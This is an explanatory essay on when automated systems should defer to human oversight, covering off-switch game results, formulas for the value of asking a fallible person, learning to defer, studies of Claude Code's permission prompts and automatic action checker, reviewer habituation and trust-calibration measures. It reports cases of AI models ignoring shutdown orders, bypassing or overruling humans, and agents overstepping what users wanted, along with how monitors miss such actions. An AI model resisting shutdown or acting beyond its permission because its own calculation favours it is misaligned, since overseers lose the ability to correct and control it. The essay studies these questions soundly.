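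If the human approves every good plan and stops every bad one, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the robot's other options, and strictly better if the plan might be either good or bad. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. An AI assistant may book a hotel for Alice, and the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the assistant is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, but asking is still slightly better (40.5 compared with 40).

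For this result to hold, the robot must be uncertain about what the human wants, because otherwise it has nothing to learn from the human's decision. The decision must also depend on whether the plan is good. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting could never be better than the robot's best alternative.

Human error weakens the second condition. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

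σ² × s − |μ| × P(correction).

Here s measures how strongly the human's chance of approving rises with the plan's value, and P(correction) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has most reason to wait when it is very uncertain (large σ) and the human judges well (large s). In the paper's example, a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the child's use of the switch would be little evidence about the driving.

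Designers could make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but it would then make worse choices. In simulations, this loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly argues that a robot with too much uncertainty asks so often that it is of little use. But too little uncertainty is dangerous. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows, for several models of human error, that a robot will keep its off switch working only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

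### The value of asking a fallible person

A simpler model gives the value of asking in terms that a site manager could estimate. Suppose an action is good with probability q, in which case it is worth U, and otherwise it costs D. A person approves good actions at rate a and stops bad ones at rate c, the person's catch rate. Acting without asking is worth

qU − (1 − q)D.

If the machine asks and follows the answer, it gains U only from the good actions that the person approves, and loses D only on the bad ones that the person misses. Asking is therefore worth

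qaU − (1 − q)(1 − c)D.

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that asking beats acting by

(1 − q)cD − q(1 − a)U,

before the cost of asking. The first term is the harm that the person prevents, and the second is the value lost when the person refuses good actions.

Take q = 0.95, U = 1, D = 10, a = 0.98 and c = 0.9. Asking prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45 and gives up an average gain of 0.95 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.019, so it is better than acting without asking by 0.431. If the loss from interrupting the person is greater than that, the machine should act without asking.

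Holding is a third option, worth 0. It is the best option when asking and acting are both worth less than 0, even if asking is much better than acting. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Case | Act | Ask | Hold | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.450 | 0.881 | 0 | Ask |
| Bad action costs only 0.2 | 0.940 | 0.930 | 0 | Act |
| Bad action costs 200 | −9.050 | −0.069 | 0 | Hold |
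| Person approves 98% of bad actions too | 0.450 | 0.441 | 0 | Act |

With the other quantities at their original values, asking is the best option when D is between about 0.42 and 186. Above that, the few bad actions the person misses do too much harm.

The formula also shows when a machine has reason to obey a refusal. In 1,000 proposals, the person in the original case refuses 45 bad actions and 19 good ones. A refused action therefore has a 30% chance of being good, and carrying it out would lose 6.7 on average. In general, asking is better than acting without asking exactly when the refused actions would do more harm than good overall. If asking has no value even when it takes no time or effort, the machine would do at least as well by ignoring a refusal.

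Neth argues that an assistant that is uncertain what a person wants will not necessarily defer to her, because it may mishear her answer or she may misreport what she wants. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, which is worth 45 on average if she does and −5 if she does not. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is better. At an error rate of 2%, about 84% of refusals are still correct, but the assistant would do better to ignore them all, because missing a good booking loses 45 on average, while making a bad one loses only 5.

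The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences exactly. Neth objects that if the human's answers can mislead the robot, whether it defers depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard to get right. A robot may also have reason to avoid asking the human if it gives extra weight to the worst outcome, or if it is not certain that it will update its beliefs correctly.

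*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) finds that a robot whose model of people allows for their mistakes has reason to ask them to confirm a choice. The crane could, for example, repeat an unusual instruction back to the rigger before acting on it.

### When the machine knows something the person does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot can have good reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human who shares its goals.

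In one example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user cannot tell whether the code is legacy or modern. The user then does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, which gives an average value of 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user then knows the code is modern whenever the assistant asks, and the average rises to 1.75. However, the assistant sometimes runs legacy code on version 2.0, which a fully informed user would have stopped.

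Garber and colleagues found that a better-informed human can give the assistant less reason to ask. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. When the user sees the full number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. A limited channel for messages can have the same effect. In both cases, better information makes new combinations of actions possible, and some of them require the assistant to act alone.

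If one party can tell the other everything it knows, the other can safely make the whole decision. In the file example, an assistant that reported the type of code could always leave the choice to the user, and the average would rise to 2. A crane that requests approval should likewise show its sensor readings, so the rigger doesn't have to guess what it has detected.

### Learning to defer

The formula requires an estimate of how reliable the person is on the kind of case at hand. In *learning to defer*, developers train a system on past cases that include both the right answer and a person's decision. The system learns to answer some cases itself and pass others to the person. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced this approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). Chow's older rule uses only the machine's own confidence, so it doesn't account for whether the person would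 do any better.

Suppose a crane's camera system and a rigger both judge whether loads are balanced.

| Kind of load | Share of loads | System right | Rigger right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 95% | 90% |
| Seen in glare | 20% | 70% | 60% |
| Unusual shape | 10% | 80% | 95% |

The system alone is right 88.5% of the time. If it defers to the human whenever its confidence is below 85%, it hands over loads seen in glare as well as unusual shapes, and accuracy falls to 88%. If it defers only on unusual shapes, accuracy rises to 90%.

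Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in 2020 how to train a system towards this better rule. When all errors are equally serious, the system should defer if the person is more likely to be right than it is. Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. Training rewards the system for giving the correct answer, and also for deferring in cases where the person was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the best rule. Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick reported in 2022 that the method can estimate the person's accuracy poorly, and proposed an alternative that estimates it better. The crane needs an accurate estimate because it has to compare the rigger's reliability with a required confidence.

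A person's reliability can also vary in ways that the training data do not record. Suppose the rigger judges unusual shapes correctly 95% of the time by day but 75% at night, and half the loads come at night. The average of 85% is better than the system's 80%, so a system that uses only the average always defers. A system that also takes the time of day into account would defer by day and decide for itself at night, which raises accuracy on these loads from 85% to 87.5%. Signs of fatigue or distraction could help in the same way, if the machine can detect them reliably.

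If the person's reliability is only uncertain, the machine can use their average catch rate, the share of bad actions they stop, for a single decision. Suppose the catch rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The average is 0.5, and with the other values from the original example, asking still beats acting by 0.231. Learning the true catch rate is slow because most proposals are good. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 0.9, the person must stop 29 bad actions without missing one. If one proposal in 20 is bad, that takes about 580 proposals.

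A system would face the same problem with each new rigger. In 2024, Dharmesh Tailor and colleagues proposed a way for a system to adapt to a new person from a small number of their decisions. Once a system defers only some cases to a person, it may also fail to detect changes in that person's judgement, because it no longer receives their decisions on the cases it keeps.

### Overriding a person who is right

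A machine that allows for human error may still override a person who is right. Suppose a crane estimates a 99.9% chance that each lift is good, when the true figure is 95%. With the other values unchanged, it calculates that asking is worth 0.011 less than acting, so it never asks and loses an average of 0.431 per lift compared with asking. Even with the right value of q, the crane would stop asking if it underestimated the rigger, for example if it estimated that the rigger approved only 90% of good lifts and caught only 10% of bad ones. In both cases, it would never receive the refusals that could correct its estimates.

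*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders. If its model of the person is correct, the robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes gives mistaken orders. But in simulations where the model left out things the person cared about, the robot disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Including irrelevant factors in the model was safer, because it made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot should obey for a trial period while checking whether its model can explain the orders, and go on obeying if it cannot.

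In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example in which there is a 10% chance that a programming error has put a plus sign where the robot's reward formula should have a minus. In half of those cases, the robot values an action at 54 when it is really worth −50. It ignores an order to shut down, because it takes the formula as given and no order can change that. The most anyone can gain in the game is 2, so this 5% risk of losing 50 makes the robot not worth using. A hard-wired shutdown that does not depend on the robot's goals makes it worth using, with an expected value of 0.9. This protection fails if the robot can avoid situations in which the shutdown works.

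These results favour treating an order to lift differently from an order to stop. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always complies may be unsafe, but that operators should sometimes overrule its refusals. The crane could hold when it doubts an order to lift, but always obey an order to stop. In the original example, for every 1,000 proposals, obeying every refusal gives up 19 good lifts worth 1 each and avoids 45 bad ones worth −10 each. This rule still works if the crane's estimates are wrong.

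The rule is less safe when stopping is dangerous, for instance when a load is hanging over a road. For such cases, the site's engineers need to decide beforehand what the crane will do on "stop", such as lowering the load at the nearest clear spot. A fixed response also helps the rigger, who can plan around it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives the same reason for a robot to commit in advance to how it will respond to commands.

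## What to do when confidence falls short

A rigger who gives the crane an 80% chance of success should not commit when L is 9, because committing would lose 1 on average. Holding avoids that loss but gives up the lift. The table uses invented figures to show what the rigger's other options might be worth.

| Option | Example | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | The crane succeeds 80% of the time | −1.00 |
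| Hold | The load stays in its frame | 0 |
| Verify | A test costs 0.1, passes 95% of the lifts that would succeed and stops 90% of those that would fail | 0.48 |
| Ask | A question costs 0.05 and reveals whether the crane intends to commit | 0.30 |
| Wait | An hour's delay costs 0.2 and has an even chance of bringing still air, in which the crane succeeds 99% of the time | 0.25 |
| Hand over | A second crane costs 0.3 and succeeds 97% of the time | 0.40 |
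| Shrink the action | A safer procedure lets the crew undo nine failures in ten, at a cost of 0.5 each | 0.53 |

Verifying is better than holding when the gain from good lifts that pass the test exceeds the loss from bad lifts that pass plus the cost of the test. In the example, 76 good lifts and two bad ones pass out of every 100, so a lift that passes has a 97% chance of success. Verifying is better than committing or holding if the rigger's initial confidence is between about 0.54 and 0.98. Below that range, too many lifts that pass the test would still fail, and above it, the test isn't worth running.

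Asking helps only if the other party can settle the doubt. The example assumes a 15% chance that the crane does not intend to commit and a 5% chance that it tries and fails. A truthful "yes" raises the rigger's confidence to 94%. If the two chances were swapped, a "yes" would raise it only to 84%, and the rigger should hold regardless of the answer.

Waiting is worth the delay when it is likely to improve the odds or bring new information. It can help if the wind may drop, but it won't fix a badly calibrated load sensor. Handing over requires a party who is more reliable on this particular lift, by enough to outweigh the penalty for the transfer. With a penalty of 0.3, the second crane must succeed more than 93% of the time.

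### Checking a long task

When a machine works through many steps, people must also decide when to check its work. If an AI agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the chance that it gets 20 steps all right is only 36%. If any mistake spoils the steps that follow, someone who checks only the final result will usually have to search the whole sequence for the first mistake and have the agent redo everything from that point. Checking after every five steps adds three interruptions but limits each search to five steps.

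*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models this trade-off by placing checks where they minimise the expected total time, including the time needed to confirm a result, find the first error, and redo the work. In a test with 48 people supervising simulated agents, the model's intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 39 people preferred them. The model assumes that right and wrong results are easy to tell apart and that the agent can redo a faulty step. It is therefore of little use for steps that nobody can undo, which need a check before they happen.

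### Making an action reversible

If the crew can undo a failure, the rigger can commit with less confidence. Suppose they can undo a share r of failures at a cost u each, and the rest still cost L. The average loss from a failure is then

L′ = ru + (1 − r)L,

and the required confidence falls to L′/(L′ + G). With L = 9, G = 1 and u = 0.5, it changes as follows.

| Share of failures the crew can undo | Average loss L′ | Required confidence |
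|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.90 |
| Half | 4.75 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 1.35 | 0.57 |
| All | 0.5 | 0.33 |

For example, the rigger might loosen the restraint without removing it until the crane has held the weight for a few seconds. This makes r high only if the crew notices a failure in time to secure the load again.

A smaller action helps if it reduces the loss (L) by a larger factor than the gain (G), or if lifting the first half of a load shows whether the crane can manage the second. If the rigger splits a load in two and each half carries half the gain and half the loss, the required confidence is still 0.9, because it depends only on the ratio of L to G.

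Many actions in software can be undone. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and in its *auto mode* another AI model checks risky actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits inside the project folder skip this check because users can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. Actions such as deleting shared data or sending code to an outside service are checked.

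Users need to know which kind of action they are approving. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants were more comfortable with limited, low-risk access, and were stricter about sensitive data and destructive actions. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests show more clearly whether an action is reversible.

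### How well people check an agent's actions

Before August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the company's evidence for replacing most of these requests with an automatic check. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. The high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, since most commands were probably harmless. Users can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design.

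A better test is to plant a command that people ought to reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while the automatic check stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, whereas the automatic check's rate did not fall.

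Using both checks would have helped very little. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the automatic check missed, about 5%. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16. A site manager who adds a person behind an automatic check therefore needs to know what share of that check's misses the person catches, which may be much lower than the person's overall catch rate.

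Readers have good reasons to be cautious about these figures. Anthropic ran the study and sells the product that comes out well. The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them no harm, and people protecting their own files may check more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between testers or tasks. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a modest bias to explain, but it compares the automatic check with ordinary clicking, not with careful review. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

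The automatic check also did somewhat worse on real mistakes. Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

People can do much better than 13.6% in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. The session was short, the descriptions were in plain language, and more than a third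 of the actions deserved a refusal. Some of the seven were fairly harmless, so approving them was not always a mistake.

By contrast, many of the approval prompts that programmers see are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents misusing files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had set the agent to run without asking, some of them to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a script may look routine even though the script could do anything.

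### What an approval is worth

If c is the catch rate, asking beats acting without asking by (1 − q)cD − q(1 − a)U, the harm prevented minus the value lost by refusing good actions. The table keeps q = 0.95, U = 1 and D = 10 from the original example but sets a, the share of good actions approved, at 0.97. Its last column shows how large D, the loss from a bad action, can be before holding becomes better than asking.

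| Checker | Catch rate | Advantage of asking over acting | Asking beats holding if D is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | 0.89 | 0.417 | 168 |
| Testers, whole study | 0.136 | 0.040 | 21 |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | −0.004 | 19 |

Acting without a check is better than holding if D is below 19, so approval from someone who catches 13.6% of bad actions justifies hardly any extra risk. Asking for approval is not worthwhile if the loss from the interruption exceeds 0.04. After 50 prompts, asking does slightly more harm than good even if the interruption causes no loss, because refusing good actions does more harm than catching bad ones prevents.

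The calculations are illustrative. The value a = 0.97 is the approval rate for all of Claude Code's prompts, good and bad, and the table applies it to the automatic check as well as to people. The values of q and D are assumptions to which the result is sensitive. If only one action in 1,000 is bad, even the automatic check is worth using at D = 10 only if it refuses fewer than about 0.9% of good actions. At that rate of bad actions, and with the testers' catch rate, asking would be worthwhile only when D is above about 220.

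It therefore makes sense to save questions for actions that could do serious harm, especially if each question makes the next answer less careful. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then becomes steadily less so. The reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous actions when sent every action, and 42% when sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. The simulation assumed this decline in reliability and did not test whether real reviewers tire in this way.

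Users could also settle some questions in advance. Some of Yan's participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. Compared with people asked about everything, they saw fewer prompts (about 11 instead of 18) but also blocked fewer of the actions that went beyond the task (40% instead of 59.6%). Most of the actions that got through did so because the participant approved them when asked. A rigger who writes "ask me" into the crane's instructions without deciding what would justify a refusal may likewise approve actions that should be refused.

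Claude Code's auto mode combines several options. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns to asking the user for approval. As a result, the user sees few requests, mostly for actions where the agent could not find a safe alternative.

### More autonomy with experience

People who use an agent for longer tend to stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work that end when the agent stops), compared with 5% among new users.

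Anthropic infers that experienced users switch from approving steps to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. If so, their trust would be better placed, since they would save their attention for the moments that need it. If they had simply stopped paying attention, interruptions would probably have fallen.

But interruptions are a poor measure of vigilance. Anthropic found that people interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving every step. People who disliked the agent would be unlikely to reach 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

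Independent evidence on code review is similarly ambiguous. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects did not rise, so the reviewers were not just becoming more lenient in general.

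Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because better code would also have raised approvals and reduced comments, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality.

The two explanations differ on whether people still catch the errors that matter. Anthropic tested this for approval prompts by planting commands, and the results suggest habituation. Its February figures do not test it for people who watch an agent and interrupt. To test that, researchers would need to plant dangerous actions in sessions that run without approvals and count how many the users stop in time. Until then, the increase in autonomy is easier to justify for actions that users can undo, because a late interruption still helps. Anthropic's own model classified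 only 0.8% of agents' actions on a separate service as irreversible, but those few may account for much of the potential loss.

### When many machines ask at once

Even an attentive person can answer only one request at a time. Suppose three supervisors answer requests from 100 cranes. Each crane requests confirmation about once an hour, independently of the others, and an answer takes a minute on average. The supervisors then share about 100 minutes of work each hour, so each is busy about 56% of the time. In the standard queueing model, a crane waits about 13 seconds on average for a supervisor.

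If a sudden gust makes all 100 cranes request confirmation at the same time, the average wait is about 16 minutes and the last crane waits 33, because the supervisors clear three requests a minute. To keep every wait to a minute or less, the company would need 50 supervisors for work that normally occupies fewer than two. If the wind persists and each crane needs another confirmation after five minutes' work, the cranes will wait about 27 minutes for every five they work.

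Normal staffing relies on requests arriving independently, so it fails when many requests have the same cause, just as backup systems fail when they share a fault. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates that 19,072 remote drivers could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated. They could not handle 147,000 requests at once, which is nearly eight for each driver. For remote operators of driverless taxis, *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) sets the number of staff in proportion to the size of the batches in which requests arrive. Waymo's taxis had this problem during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law.

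Waiting also does more harm when many requests arrive at once. One crane that holds may delay one lift, but 100 cranes holding suspended loads can block the site and keep crews from reaching the cranes in trouble. The value of holding, v, is then well below zero, and hurried supervisors are probably less likely to catch a mistake.

Adding staff is only one remedy. If all the cranes send requests about the same gust, a supervisor can check the wind once and send one answer to all of them. The supervisor can also answer requests about suspended loads before those about loads still in their frames. If cranes that get no answer must lower their loads at the nearest clear spot, the site needs enough clear spots for all the cranes that might do so at once.

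## Measuring and correcting miscalibrated trust

Asking riggers how much they trust a crane's software, or counting how often they follow it, would not show a site manager who suspects they trust it too much whether their trust is calibrated.

Suppose the software judges whether 100 loads are balanced and gets 80 right. Two riggers each follow its verdict 80 times. The first overrules only the 20 wrong verdicts and so is right about every load. The second overrules 20 right verdicts and follows all 20 wrong ones, and so is right about only 60 loads. Yet both agree with the software 80% of the time, which matches its accuracy, and both could truthfully report 80% trust on a questionnaire.

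People may not distinguish between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy when a questionnaire asks about each. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK rate their trust in each of an AI's assessments of skin lesions, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect, so the questions measured nearly the same thing.

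Confidence ratings can also rise when decisions do not improve. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 people find the missing panel in visual patterns. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation of it, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was about the same, 48.8%, after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

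### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for tasks in which a person answers alone, sees a system's advice and then gives a final answer.

- *Relative AI reliance* covers the cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers the cases in which the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the right answer.

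Suppose a rigger judges many loads with the software's help. In 60 cases, the rigger is wrong at first while the software is right, and the rigger switches to the software's answer in 45 of them. Relative AI reliance is 45/60, or 0.75. In 20 cases, the rigger is right at first while the software is wrong, and the rigger keeps the right answer in 12. Relative self-reliance is 12/20, or 0.60. The rigger has made 15 errors of under-reliance and 8 of over-reliance.

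The scores need to be read together, because a rigger who always switched would score 1 and 0, and one who never switched would score 0 and 1. With only two possible answers, the scores of someone who switched at random would add up to about 1. This rigger's scores add up to 1.35, which suggests some ability to tell good advice from bad. But the score of 0.60 is based on only 20 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.78.

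An older measure counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of such measures, that this method cannot distinguish people who gave in to bad advice from people who had already made the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues' two measures avoid this problem by excluding cases in which the first answer and the advice were both right or both wrong. But if a rigger and the software advising them both wrongly classify a load as balanced, neither measure will count the case, even when an accident follows.

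### Weighting errors by their severity

The two scores also don't measure how much harm each error does. Suppose that in the 15 cases of under-reliance, the rigger wrongly thought a load was unbalanced and left it in its frame, losing a gain of 1 each time. In the eight cases of over-reliance, the rigger rightly thought a load was unbalanced but accepted the software's verdict, and each lift failed with a loss of 99. Under-reliance then loses 15 in total and over-reliance loses 792, so over-reliance accounts for 98% of the loss but only about a third of the errors.

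If instead the software were over-cautious and the rigger bold, the loss from under-reliance errors would be 1,485 and the loss from over-reliance errors only 8. The scores are 0.75 and 0.60 in both situations.

Severity also determines whether the rigger's judgement about when to follow the software is worth having. The table compares the rigger's total loss in these 80 cases with the total losses under two fixed policies, counting each under-reliance error as a loss of 1.

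| Loss from each over-reliance error | Rigger's choices | Always follow the software | Always keep the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 39 | 60 | 60 |
| 99 | 807 | 1,980 | 60 |

The rigger's choices beat both policies only when an over-reliance error is between 1.25 and about 5.6 times as bad as an under-reliance error. If it is 99 times as bad, the rigger would have done far better to ignore the software whenever the two disagreed.

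A correction can therefore reduce accuracy and still be an improvement. Suppose a new display lowers relative AI reliance from 0.75 to 0.50 but raises relative self-reliance from 0.60 to 0.70. Errors rise from 23 to 36, but with a loss of 99 for each over-reliance error, the total loss falls from 807 to 624.

### Comparing people with the best possible decisions

In 2024, Ziyang Guo and colleagues proposed a measure that accounts for the stakes. It compares a person's payoff with that of a decision-maker who uses the same information perfectly. It then separates the loss from following advice too often or too rarely from the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

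If the rigger had enough information to tell every right verdict from every wrong one, an ideal decision-maker with the same information would have followed the software in 60 of the 80 disagreements. The rigger followed it in 53, and it was right in 45 of those. Someone who also followed 53 verdicts, but only right ones, would have missed seven right verdicts and lost 7. The rigger lost 807, and the other 800 comes from choosing the wrong verdicts to follow.

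The division depends on what the rigger could have known. If the rigger could not have told the software's right verdicts from its wrong ones, the best policy at these stakes would have been to keep the first answer every time, and the main fault would have been following the software too often. Researchers who use this measure must therefore specify both the payoffs and the information the person had, which is more work than counting errors.

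In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) used a simpler measure, the total reward for the best possible decisions minus the reward the team earned. They tried to reduce this gap with a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that chooses an option using information about each case and learns from the reward that follows. Theirs estimated the best answer from the details of the case and the opinions of the human, the AI and the team.

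One of Henrique and Santos's three datasets contained 8,619 diagnoses of bowel growths by doctors with AI assistance. A right diagnosis scored 1 and a wrong one −1. The doctors scored 5,979, the AI alone scored 6,303, and the best of three algorithms scored about 7,858. With that algorithm, the gap to the best possible score fell from the doctors' 2,640 to about 761. Overall, Henrique and Santos report 10% to 38% more reward.

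These results suggest that the teams failed to use some of the information in their own opinions. The results do not show that people would make better decisions with the algorithm's help, because the researchers calculated everything afterwards from existing data. A different algorithm did best on each dataset, and one of the three algorithms did worse than the human–AI teams on two datasets. The method also assumes that the outcome is known immediately after each decision.

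The gap measures distance from a perfect score, so it widens when cases are hard, even if nobody had the information to do better. This is a weakness in a measure of calibration, and Guo and colleagues' measure avoids it. The scoring of the diagnoses also treated both kinds of error as equally serious, although researchers could use the same formula with unequal rewards.

### What studies record

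Raees and Papangelis searched for peer-reviewed studies published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance by what people did rather than what they said, and found 22.

| Measure | Studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| How often people agreed with the advice | 8 |
| How often people changed their answer after advice | 8 |
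| Accuracy when the first answer and the advice differed | 5 |

None of these measures accounts for how serious an error is. Researchers recorded over-reliance more often than under-reliance, so they could have missed corrections that reduce over-reliance by increasing under-reliance. The field probably does worse than the table suggests, because Raees and Papangelis left out studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or changes of answer.

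Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, often for tasks that had little to do with their own work, and about a third used a simulated AI. Most of the studies measured reliance at one point in time rather than tracking how it developed. The results may therefore not apply to a rigger who has worked with the same crane for a year.

### Showing confidence or reasons

The most obvious correction is to show people how confident the machine is. They can learn what confidence figures mean if they get regular feedback, but showing the figures alone has had mixed results. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found that showing an AI's confidence in each case improved trust calibration but not performance. Raees and Papangelis list uncertainty displays among the corrections with no clear effect on appropriate reliance.

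Confidence figures help only if they show who is right when the person and the machine disagree, and figures that are informative over all cases can still be useless in those cases. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied two quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. When the humans and an AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's stated confidence was hardly better than chance.

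After the study of visual puzzles with 27 people, Cohen and colleagues compared several kinds of help in two larger experiments. They gave 100 people visual puzzles and another 80 people logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. Each group of 20 saw one form of help, apart from one group in the puzzle experiment that worked alone. The researchers selected questions so that the AI's answer was right six times out of ten. The table shows the main results. (The accuracy for visual puzzles with AI explanations follows from the other two figures in its row.)

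| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic questions | Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
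| Logic questions | AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, no form of extra help was significantly better than the AI's answer alone. On the logic questions, AI explanations were clearly the best, and only they raised people's accuracy above the AI's 60%. Even so, participants left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the large difference in accuracy.

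These results support the objection that no correction works best for every task. This is probably because people can check a written argument against the wording of a logic question more easily than they can check a verbal description against a visual pattern. The experiments cannot confirm this because the AI system also differed between tasks. ChatGPT-5 wrote the logic explanations, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote those for the puzzles.

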